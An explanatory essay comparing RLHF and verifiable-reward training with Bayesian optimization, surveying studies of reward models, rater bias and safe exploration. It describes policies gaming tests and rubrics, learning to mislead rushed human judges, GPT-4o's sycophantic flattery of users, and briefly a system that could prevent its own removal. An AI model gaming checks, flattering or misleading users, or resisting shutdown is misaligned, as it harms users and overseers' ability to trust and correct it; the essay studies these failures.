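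The new reward model then stayed fixed throughout the next run. The experiment shows that one round of corrections for known exploits isn't enough, which is consistent with the overoptimization that Wolf and colleagues found within each of their rounds. It doesn't show what would have happened if psychologists had kept comparing the policy's newest replies.

The small change in test accuracy is also hard to interpret, because a reward model can get much better at judging replies that only a heavily trained policy gives without getting noticeably better on ordinary comparisons.

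### Can accurate feedback make the errors worse?

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), argues that a reward model often keeps its blind spots even as it and the policy adapt to each other. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) suggest that this can happen because the policy determines which answers the reward model learns from next, but ordinary training ignores this influence. Retraining on those answers can then reinforce the errors that the policy exploits.

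In one simulation, an answer is a point in ten dimensions, and its true value falls quickly with distance from an ideal point. The reward model is a small neural network that receives five new, exact scores after every round of policy training and trains on the 50 scores in its memory. The policy first moved toward the ideal point and then drifted away, even though the scores were always correct. This happened mostly when the network was too small to represent the true objective, and a larger network often helped substantially.

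A simpler example shows why the reward model's size matters. Suppose answers come in five lengths, with true values of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, and the reward model can only fit a straight line. It learns from scores at the three shortest lengths that longer is better, so the policy moves to the longest answers. The new scores there fall with length. If the developers fit the line to only the newest scores, the policy goes back to the shortest answers and the cycle starts again. If they fit it to all five lengths, the line is flat and gives the policy no guidance. A reward model that can fit a curve finds the peak at the middle length.

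Queries at the chosen points repair a surrogate only if it can represent the true objective, or at least approximate it closely near the best points. The regret bound for GP-UCB ensures this by assuming that the engineer has the right kernel. Large reward models probably fail this condition less often than small ones, but a model that scores each reply separately can't represent a dislike of repetition across replies, whatever its size.

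Gauthier and colleagues' remedy is to have the policy anticipate the next update. If the reward model takes a small training step of size $\eta$ on answer $x$, its score there changes by roughly

$$r_{\text{new}}(x) - r_{\text{old}}(x) \approx -\eta\,\big(r_{\text{old}}(x) - f(x)\big)\,\big\|\nabla r_{\text{old}}(x)\big\|^2,$$

where the gradient is with respect to the reward model's parameters. The score of an overrated answer will fall. The method adds a multiple of this expected change to the answer's current score, so the policy has less reason to choose answers that the reward model is about to mark down. Since $f(x)$ is normally unknown, a second version estimates the error from how the reward model's predictions changed at the last update.

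The correction was also tested on a language model with a billion parameters, in one version with access to the true preferences and another that only estimates them. Leaving out ties, a judge model preferred the first version's answers to those of ordinary repeated RLHF in 63% of comparisons, and the second version's in 55%. These results show that the correction helps, but not that ordinary retraining made the policy worse than it was at the start. Only the final layer of the reward model was trained, which limits what it can learn from new labels. The first version received extra information about the true objective, so part of its advantage may come from what amounts to more queries.

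### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues' own solution leaves the reward model alone and corrects its scores while the policy trains. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's recent replies together with their reward model scores. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and can add one new penalty to a list. A second, smaller language model checks all 512 replies in each step against the list. The reward is then

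$$r(x) - 0.5\,n(x),$$

where $n(x)$ is the number of penalties that the reply triggers. A penalty leaves the list when none of the policy's replies trigger it any more.

These are the benchmark scores with and without the penalties:

| Task | Reward model alone, highest | Reward model alone, after 200 steps | With penalties, highest | With penalties, after 200 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
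| Counseling (1 to 6) | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Writing (out of 100) | 58.9 | 54.8 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The policies trained with penalties reached higher peaks and lost less afterwards, even though their reward model scores were lower. In counseling, the language model wrote 20 penalties during the run. At the end, replies from the policy trained without penalties triggered more than four of them on average, compared with fewer than two for the policy trained with them. Some of the most common habits became rarer but didn't disappear.

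The share of replies beginning with "Okay" at first grew just as it had without penalties, and stopped growing only after the list included a penalty for that opening. The method can therefore respond to a bad habit only after it has appeared. But it can do so during the run, and because the language model reads many replies together, it can notice a pattern that is harmless in any single reply.

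The language model GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and was also the main judge in both benchmarks, so some of the improvement could come from training the policy to match that model's preferences. Changes in easily counted habits, such as using "Okay", don't depend on those preferences, but they also don't show how much better the replies are for patients.

Another model checks every reply, so the penalties work a bit like measurements at the points the policy has moved to. But that model can miss an exploit or penalize something that people like. It is a second surrogate with different errors, which helps as long as the policy doesn't learn to exploit both.

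### How much does anyone score?

GP-UCB measures the objective at every point it chooses, whereas in the experiments with language models and game-playing agents, raters scored a much smaller share of what the policy produced.

| Experiment | What the raters or their stand-in scored | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GP-UCB | Every chosen point | 100% |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | 5,500 pairs of clips, 25 time steps each, out of 50 million steps | 0.6% |
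| Asghari and colleagues, online variants | 128 of every 2,048 answers | 6% |
| Baldo and colleagues, policy training | None of about 100,000 replies | 0% |

This comparison with Bayesian optimization makes RLHF look worse than it is. An engineer's computer also evaluates the surrogate at thousands of locations to find the one whose predicted range has the highest upper end, and the engineer takes a reading only there. Similarly, the outputs that the reward model scores during training are part of the search for a good policy. The policy that comes out of this search is the nearest equivalent of a chosen point, and raters can compare a sample of its answers before the next update.

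However, a sample can miss rare failures. If a policy gives a terrible answer one time in a thousand, a sample of 100 answers has a 90% chance of including none, and a sample of 2,000 has a 14% chance. Even if a terrible answer turns up, the single comparison that contains it may change the reward model very little.

Raters also may not see the answers that affect training most. In Asghari and colleagues' online variant, raters compare two of the 16 answers, chosen at random, while the policy also learns from the answers that the reward model ranks highest and lowest. GP-UCB would have queried the top-ranked answer. After each batch, the policy learns from another 64 prompts for which raters compare no answers. The next batch of labels comes soon, so a mistake has little time to affect training, but whether raters ever see the most overrated answers depends partly on chance.

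In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) kept the reward model fixed but replaced its scores with gold scores for a random share of answers during training, and they varied that share. The gold score was the average of the scores from two reward models with 8 billion parameters, while the policies had between 1 and 2 billion. If the reward model had overrated a sampled answer by more than a set tolerance, the answer also received a penalty proportional to the excess.

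The fine was reduced as more answers were sampled, so that the expected fine for a given excess stayed the same. Raising the share of answers sampled from 2% to 20% increased the policy's win rate with judge models by about 4 percentage points. Sampling few answers and fining them heavily was barely better than not sampling at all. In a standard run of about 307,000 answers, 2% is about 6,000 gold scores and 20% is about 61,000. Scoring that many answers is affordable with a model but expensive with people.

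Wang and colleagues interpret the result in terms of how often an offender gets caught, as in the economics of law enforcement. A simpler explanation may account for part of it. Let $e$ be the amount by which the reward model overrates an answer, $a$ the tolerance, $q$ the share of answers sampled and $c$ the expected fine per unit of excess. On average, the answer then receives

$$r(x) - q\,e - c\,\max(0,\, e-a).$$

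The middle term depends on $q$, but the last one doesn't. Even without a fine, sampling 20% of answers removes a fifth of the error on average, while sampling 2% removes a fiftieth. More frequent checks therefore also make the average reward more accurate.

It is less clear whether developers should choose what to score or pick at random. Christiano and colleagues asked about clips on which several reward models disagreed, and in some tasks this worked worse than random selection. Asghari and colleagues got their best results when they chose pairs by disagreement. Wang and colleagues found that random checks were as effective, per check, as checks on answers that looked suspicious. They also found slightly more answers than expected just below the targeted rule's threshold for a check. This may be an early sign that the policy was learning to stay under the threshold, which random checks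 don't have.

In all the schemes with rounds, the last policy is trained against a reward model that has learned from the previous policy's answers, but nobody has scored the last policy's own answers. If developers release it without further checks, they give up GP-UCB's assurance, which is about measured points. They can recover some of that assurance with little extra work by having people compare the last few policies and keeping the best, much as Asghari and colleagues did for the offline variant with their simulated rater.

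Some guarantees for online RLHF hold even with very few scores, but only for much simpler problems. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, consider a finite list of possible answers and no prompts. In each round, a rater compares one answer from each of the two latest policies, and the algorithm refits the reward model with a bonus for uncertainty. Under further assumptions, cumulative regret after $T$ rounds grows at most like $T^{(\tau+1)/(\tau+2)}$, where $\tau$ is the weight of the KL penalty, so the average regret goes to zero with a single comparison per round. But the bound also grows with the square of the number of possible answers, so it is of little use for a language model. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) studies the more practical case of a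 large batch of comparisons between updates, which need not do much harm in the long run if the results for batches of queries carry over. The method of exploration matters too. Li and Yan construct a problem with just three answers in which an earlier method has at least a 16% chance of losing at least half a point in every round after the first, for a number of rounds exponential in $1/\tau$. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that a common exploration bonus has no effect on the resulting policy under the usual KL penalty. Without a working bonus, according to earlier research they cite, the number of comparisons needed can also be exponential in $1/\tau$.

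## Do human ratings and automatic tests count as queries of the true objective?

As new scores come in, the surrogate learns to predict whatever they measure. The regret bound of Srinivas and colleagues requires each score to be the true value plus an error that averages to zero given everything before it. So the bound can hold when a rater is often wrong, as long as the errors cancel out, but it doesn't cover a rater who is consistently too generous to one kind of answer.

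### The cost of a biased score

Suppose raters return $g(x) = f(x) + b(x)$ plus random noise, where $b$ is their bias. If $g$ is smooth enough for the kernel, the regret bound still holds, but it concerns $g$. Let $x_f$ be the best option for $f$ and $x_g$ the best for $g$. An optimizer that ends up at $x_g$ loses

$$f(x_f) - f(x_g) = \big(g(x_f) - g(x_g)\big) + \big(b(x_g) - b(x_f)\big) \;\le\; b(x_g) - b(x_f),$$

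because $g(x_f)$ can't exceed $g(x_g)$. A bias that is the same for every option does no harm. The loss comes from raters favoring the chosen option more than the best one.

The same calculation applies to every round of GP-UCB. The true regret in a round is at most the regret measured by $g$, plus $b(x_t) - b(x_f)$. As ratings come in, the average regret measured by $g$ goes to zero, but the average of $b(x_t) - b(x_f)$ might not.

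For example, answer A is correct and admits some uncertainty, while answer B is partly wrong but sounds confident. Their true values are 1 and 0.4. Raters judge A fairly and overrate B by 0.8, so the average ratings approach 1 and 1.2. Choosing B loses 0.6, which is within the limit of 0.8. If single ratings have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, this is how often B comes out ahead:

| Ratings of each answer | Chance that B has the higher average |
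| --- | --- |
| 1 | 56% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 100 | 92% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% |

When ratings are biased, more queries shrink the optimizer's uncertainty around the wrong value. If a Gaussian process starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for B, then after 1,000 ratings its band of two standard deviations runs from 1.14 to 1.26, and the true value of 0.4 is about 25 standard deviations below the mean. New raters with the same bias wouldn't expose the problem, although a second set of scores would reveal an option that scored highest because of random error.

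Whether ratings have a bias depends on what the developers want. If they want answers that people approve of, approval is the true objective and $b$ is zero. If they want correct answers, $b$ is large wherever a wrong answer looks right.

### People rating a trained policy

Raters' errors don't always cancel out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that annotators' inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was systematic and leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by over 13 points out of 100. Removing purely random errors would be unlikely to shift the averages that much, though the shift doesn't show which set of ratings is closer to the truth.

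*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people judge a policy's answers less accurately after the policy is trained with RLHF. In a reading task, the policy answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In a programming task, it wrote Python programs. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could compare people's judgments with the true objective.

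The researchers trained one reading policy against a reward model fitted to people's judgments of such arguments, and another against a reward model fitted to general preferences between chatbots' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

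The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge answers from before and after training. The judges didn't know which version wrote each answer, and they earned more for correct judgments. They had 3 minutes for each reading question and 10 for each program. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the policy got wrong.

| Task and training score | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after |
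| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose after training, while correctness barely changed. The judges seemed to try at least as hard as before, since they spent slightly more time on the programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the average passage had about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a person reading at ordinary speed can read roughly a fifth of that in three minutes.

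These people scored the trained policy's answers, a step that basic RLHF doesn't include. If developers had added the scores to the reward model's training data, they would have labeled most of these wrong reading answers as correct.

Later work casts doubt on the proposed cause of the effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models in the reading task never received the passage. Without the passage, the reward models couldn't check an answer and could reward only how convincing the answer sounded. The policy received the passage, but the code cut it so short that in 86–88% of cases the policy couldn't have worked out the answer.

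Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences, giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward model's score. When they used the newer model but cut the passages as before, the policy learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as its score rose. They tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. They found that the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task.

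The forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage to imitate raters who have no time to check it.

The critique is convincing about the training setup, so the study is weak evidence that well-run RLHF teaches policies to mislead. But the critique doesn't challenge the measurements of human judgment. People with little time approved one policy's wrong answers far more often than another's. Their bias therefore depends on which answers they see, and a policy can move toward the answers where that bias is largest.

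*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the highest satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On one of the paper's benchmarks, four kinds of misleading language also became more common, including unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead).

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback from a product's own users has produced misleading behavior in practice. OpenAI describes a related failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On April 24 and 25, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

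The update combined several changes, including an added reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and notes that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

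Before the release, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence about the new model:

| Evidence | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Automatic evaluations, including tests of behavior | Generally good |
| Trial with a small share of users | They seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behavior was slightly off |
| Evaluation of sycophancy | None in the release process |

The trial with users comes close to a query in Bayesian optimization, because real people scored the model that OpenAI had selected. The model scored well, and OpenAI released it because of that result. More users in the same trial would probably have made the result more certain without changing it. The experts' doubts came from judging the model in a different way.

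*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first statement, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user who gets a flattering answer may press thumbs-up now and be worse off a month later. The score then comes too early to measure what the developers want, and collecting more early scores won't fix that.

### Tests that score every output

Developers can avoid using human raters where a program can check the answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the program compares an answer with a known solution or runs the policy's code against a set of tests. It scores every output during training, including those the policy has only just started to produce, so no queries are missing, although a test can still score an output incorrectly.

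Random errors are fairly harmless. Let $f$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and suppose each run of the test gives the wrong verdict with probability $e$, whatever the answer. The average score is then

$$(1-e)f + e(1-f) = e + (1-2e)f.$$

With $e = 0.2$, correct answers get 0.8 on average and wrong ones get 0.2. The signal is weaker, but correct answers still score higher on average. Most tests, however, give the same result every time they run on the same answer. If a test accepts a wrong answer once, it will keep accepting it, and the policy can learn to give more answers like it.

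This difference may explain part of a disagreement that *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes. One view is that training tolerates error rates of up to 20% in the test, and that any exploitation of the test was already present in the model before training. The other is that training amplifies exploitation, and that systematic errors can delay learning, stop it or make it collapse.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that watching training can't reveal a fixed test's mistakes. They compare two cases with the same test. In one, every answer the test accepts is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. Training uses only the test's verdicts, so it produces the same answers and scores with the same probabilities in both cases, and no program can tell them apart by reading the training record. A reading at a new location could distinguish the two functions that pass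 through the same readings, but even a complete set of verdicts can't distinguish these two cases.

They also derive when the mistakes spread. Let $q$ be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Let $s_C$, $s_W$ and $s_R$ be the gradients, with respect to the policy's parameters, of the log-probabilities of giving a correct answer, a wrong answer that the test accepts, and an answer that it rejects. If the test accepts every correct answer, $q$ grows exactly when

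$$(s_W - s_C)^\top(s_C - s_R) + q\,\|s_W - s_C\|^2 > 0.$$

The first term is positive when changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones favor accepted errors even more. This can happen when passing the test is easier than doing the task. The second term is never negative, and it grows with $q$ if the gradients stay the same, so errors that are already common tend to spread faster. In simulations that started with $q = 0.1$, both the test score and correctness improved. With $q = 0.3$, correctness rose and then fell, and with $q = 0.5$ it fell throughout.

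In an experiment with a small language model, Moya and colleagues used a test that checked only part of each answer and gave the model an easy way to pass without doing the task. They first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that passed the test and 40% answers that failed it. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts passed the test, but only 2.2% were correct.

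The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty doesn't predict such a collapse. It multiplies the probability of every accepted answer to a prompt by the same factor, so if the policy starts with the proportions in the mixture, about half of its accepted answers should stay correct. But actual training changes parameters that many answers share, and here those changes favored the easier way to pass.

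The researchers then audited accepted answers for true correctness and used the results to adjust the training. Of the final answers, 97.2% were correct when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. These audits are queries of the true objective at outputs the policy chose, and they worked even when they covered only a quarter of the accepted answers. The task was favorable because most errors probably came from the one shortcut the researchers had provided. A quarter might not be enough if there were many unrelated kinds of error.

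The problem also appears outside experiments designed to produce it. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks that required inferring a general rule from examples. Models trained with verifiable rewards, such as GPT-5, often passed the check without stating a general rule. Models without such training, such as GPT-4.5, didn't do this. This suggests that the training is responsible, although the models also differ in other ways.

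An AI agent's work can also pass a test and fall short of the goal even if the agent doesn't exploit the test. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers of real software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. METR, which evaluates AI models, notes that the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would. Still, if a developer wants code that a project can use, these tests overrate about half of the changes that pass.

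Tests can also underrate correct answers. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests from software projects can be too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one specific change and not every valid solution. Then $b$ is negative for some correct answers. The limit on the loss, $b(x_g) - b(x_f)$, grows when a test underrates the best option, just as it does when the test overrates another.

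### Rubrics

For questions without a checkable answer, developers can write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This reward can be biased because the model misapplies the criteria or because the criteria leave out something important.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong model as the judge. At regular intervals, they used three leading models to check whether the policy's answers met the criteria it had just begun to receive credit for.

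On medical questions with the weak judge, all three models rejected 39% of the new credits early in training and 65% later. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

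Training with a stronger judge didn't fix the rubric's flaws. When the three models compared medical answers using the rubric, they rated the policy trained with the strong judge higher than the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they rated the untrained one higher on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% penalized errors or unwanted content.

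All of these judges are language models, and each configuration had a single training run. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar split in clinical consultation, with several runs and two model sizes. The rubric's score for coverage rose by 5 points, while appropriateness, which training didn't reward, fell by 28 points, to less than half of where it started. Two judges from different model families, working without a rubric, preferred the untrained model. A judge from the same family as the training reward also preferred it, but by a smaller margin, as we would expect if it shares some of the reward's errors.

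A judge's accuracy before training is also a poor guide to how accurate it will remain during training. The weak judge of Mahmoud and colleagues agreed with the majority of the three models on 83% of medical criteria when it scored the untrained policy's answers. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of automatic checks for robots, makes the general point that accuracy on unoptimized outputs overstates a check's value for training. The coverage problem therefore also applies to the evidence that the test works.

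### Do checkable answers solve the problem?

Developers can often train on checkable answers for much longer than on a preference model before quality declines, which weighs against the evidence above. This is because a reward model extrapolates from comparisons, so its errors tend to grow as the policy's outputs become less like the ones compared. A program that checks a final number against the known solution applies the same rule even to answers no one has seen before.

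Several of these experiments support the reply. Wen and colleagues also trained policies on correctness itself, and those policies became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. In the medical experiment, improvement lasted longer with the strong judge than with the weak one. In the simulations by Moya and colleagues, a test that accepted few errors raised correctness along with the score.

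If the goal is the right final number, the check is close to a query of the true objective, with $b$ near zero for nearly every answer the policy gives. This training resembles Bayesian optimization more closely than basic RLHF does. The resemblance weakens if the developer also cares about the policy's reasoning, because a check of the final answer gives the same score to a valid derivation and to a guess with made-up reasoning, as Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking.

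So the advantage applies only to what the program checks. It doesn't extend to advice, counseling or medical explanations just because someone has broken the judgment into a list of criteria.

### When a mistake can't be undone

Obtaining a score may do too much harm, even if the score measures the true objective perfectly. The regret bound counts each bad choice only in the round it happens, and assumes that the engineer can then choose again from the same options with the same values. This assumption fails if a choice destroys the equipment, kills a patient or otherwise removes later options.

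Suppose option A is worth 1 per round. Option B has a 90% chance of being worth 1.1 per round and a 10% chance of being worth 0. One reading of B shows which it is. In the irreversible case, a bad B also makes every later round worth 0, whatever the engineer chooses. These are the totals over 100 rounds:

| Plan | B is good | B is bad, mistake reversible | B is bad, mistake irreversible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
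| Always choose A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Try B once, then keep the better option | 110 | 99 | 0 |

If the mistake is reversible, trying B is worth 108.9 on average and is clearly right. If it is irreversible, trying B is worth 99 on average, so the engineer should never try it. A longer run doesn't help, because B's expected value per round is only $0.9 \times 1.1 = 0.99$.

No rule can guarantee that average regret goes to zero here. A rule that never tries B loses 0.1 in every round if B is good, and a rule that tries it loses everything afterwards if B is bad. Until someone tries B, the two cases produce the same readings. Optimism is especially dangerous here, since GP-UCB ranks B above A on the chance that B is better.

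*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents an algorithm called SafeOpt, which queries a point only if the evidence so far suggests it is safe, meaning that its value is at least some threshold $h$. One of the paper's applications is electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, where a bad setting could hurt the patient.

It starts from one or more settings that the engineer already knows to be safe, and it assumes that $f$ changes by at most $\ell$ per unit of distance. If $L(x)$ is the lower end of the confidence band at a safe point $x$, then another point $x'$ also counts as safe when

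$$L(x) - \ell\,|x - x'| \;\ge\; h.$$

With $h = 0$, $\ell = 2$ and $L(x) = 0.8$, every setting within 0.4 of $x$ counts as safe. If readings at the edge of this region then raise the lower end there to 0.6, the region extends by another 0.3. SafeOpt considers the safe points that might be the best or might enlarge the region, and queries the one with the widest band. With high probability it never queries an unsafe point, and it eventually gets close to the best point it can reach through safe ones.

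Because it avoids unsafe settings, SafeOpt may never find the best option overall. If a strip of unsafe settings separates the starting point from a much better region, SafeOpt won't reach that region. It also uses some queries to enlarge the safe region, even where the values are unlikely to be the highest.

SafeOpt's guarantee needs a valid confidence band, a correct limit $\ell$ and at least one safe starting point. The limit is hard to supply for a language model, because changing one word in medical advice can make it deadly. The readings must also measure safety without bias. If raters overrate every setting by 0.5, SafeOpt can treat settings with true values as low as −0.5 as safe. So even a method that chooses its queries cautiously needs a score that tracks the objective.

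The GPT-4o update was a bad choice that OpenAI could mostly undo. By Sunday, April 27, the model was clearly behaving badly. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and restored the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. But restoring the old model didn't reverse what users had done on the updated model's advice, and this remedy wouldn't work on a system that could prevent its own removal.

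### Three conditions for the comparison

The guarantees of Bayesian optimization are a useful guide to training on a learned or automatic score only under three conditions:

1. The score tracks the true objective. Random errors and a constant bias are acceptable, but the score must not favor the outputs that optimization selects over better ones.
2. The score reaches those outputs during the run, and often enough to correct the surrogate before the policy has moved far beyond it.
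3. A bad query is affordable, so that the developers can learn from it and choose again.

Meeting one condition often makes another harder to meet. Automatic tests cover every output, but they measure only part of what developers want. Experts with plenty of time can judge much more of it, but only for a small sample of outputs. Releasing a model to the public shows how it affects people over months, but by then any harm has happened.
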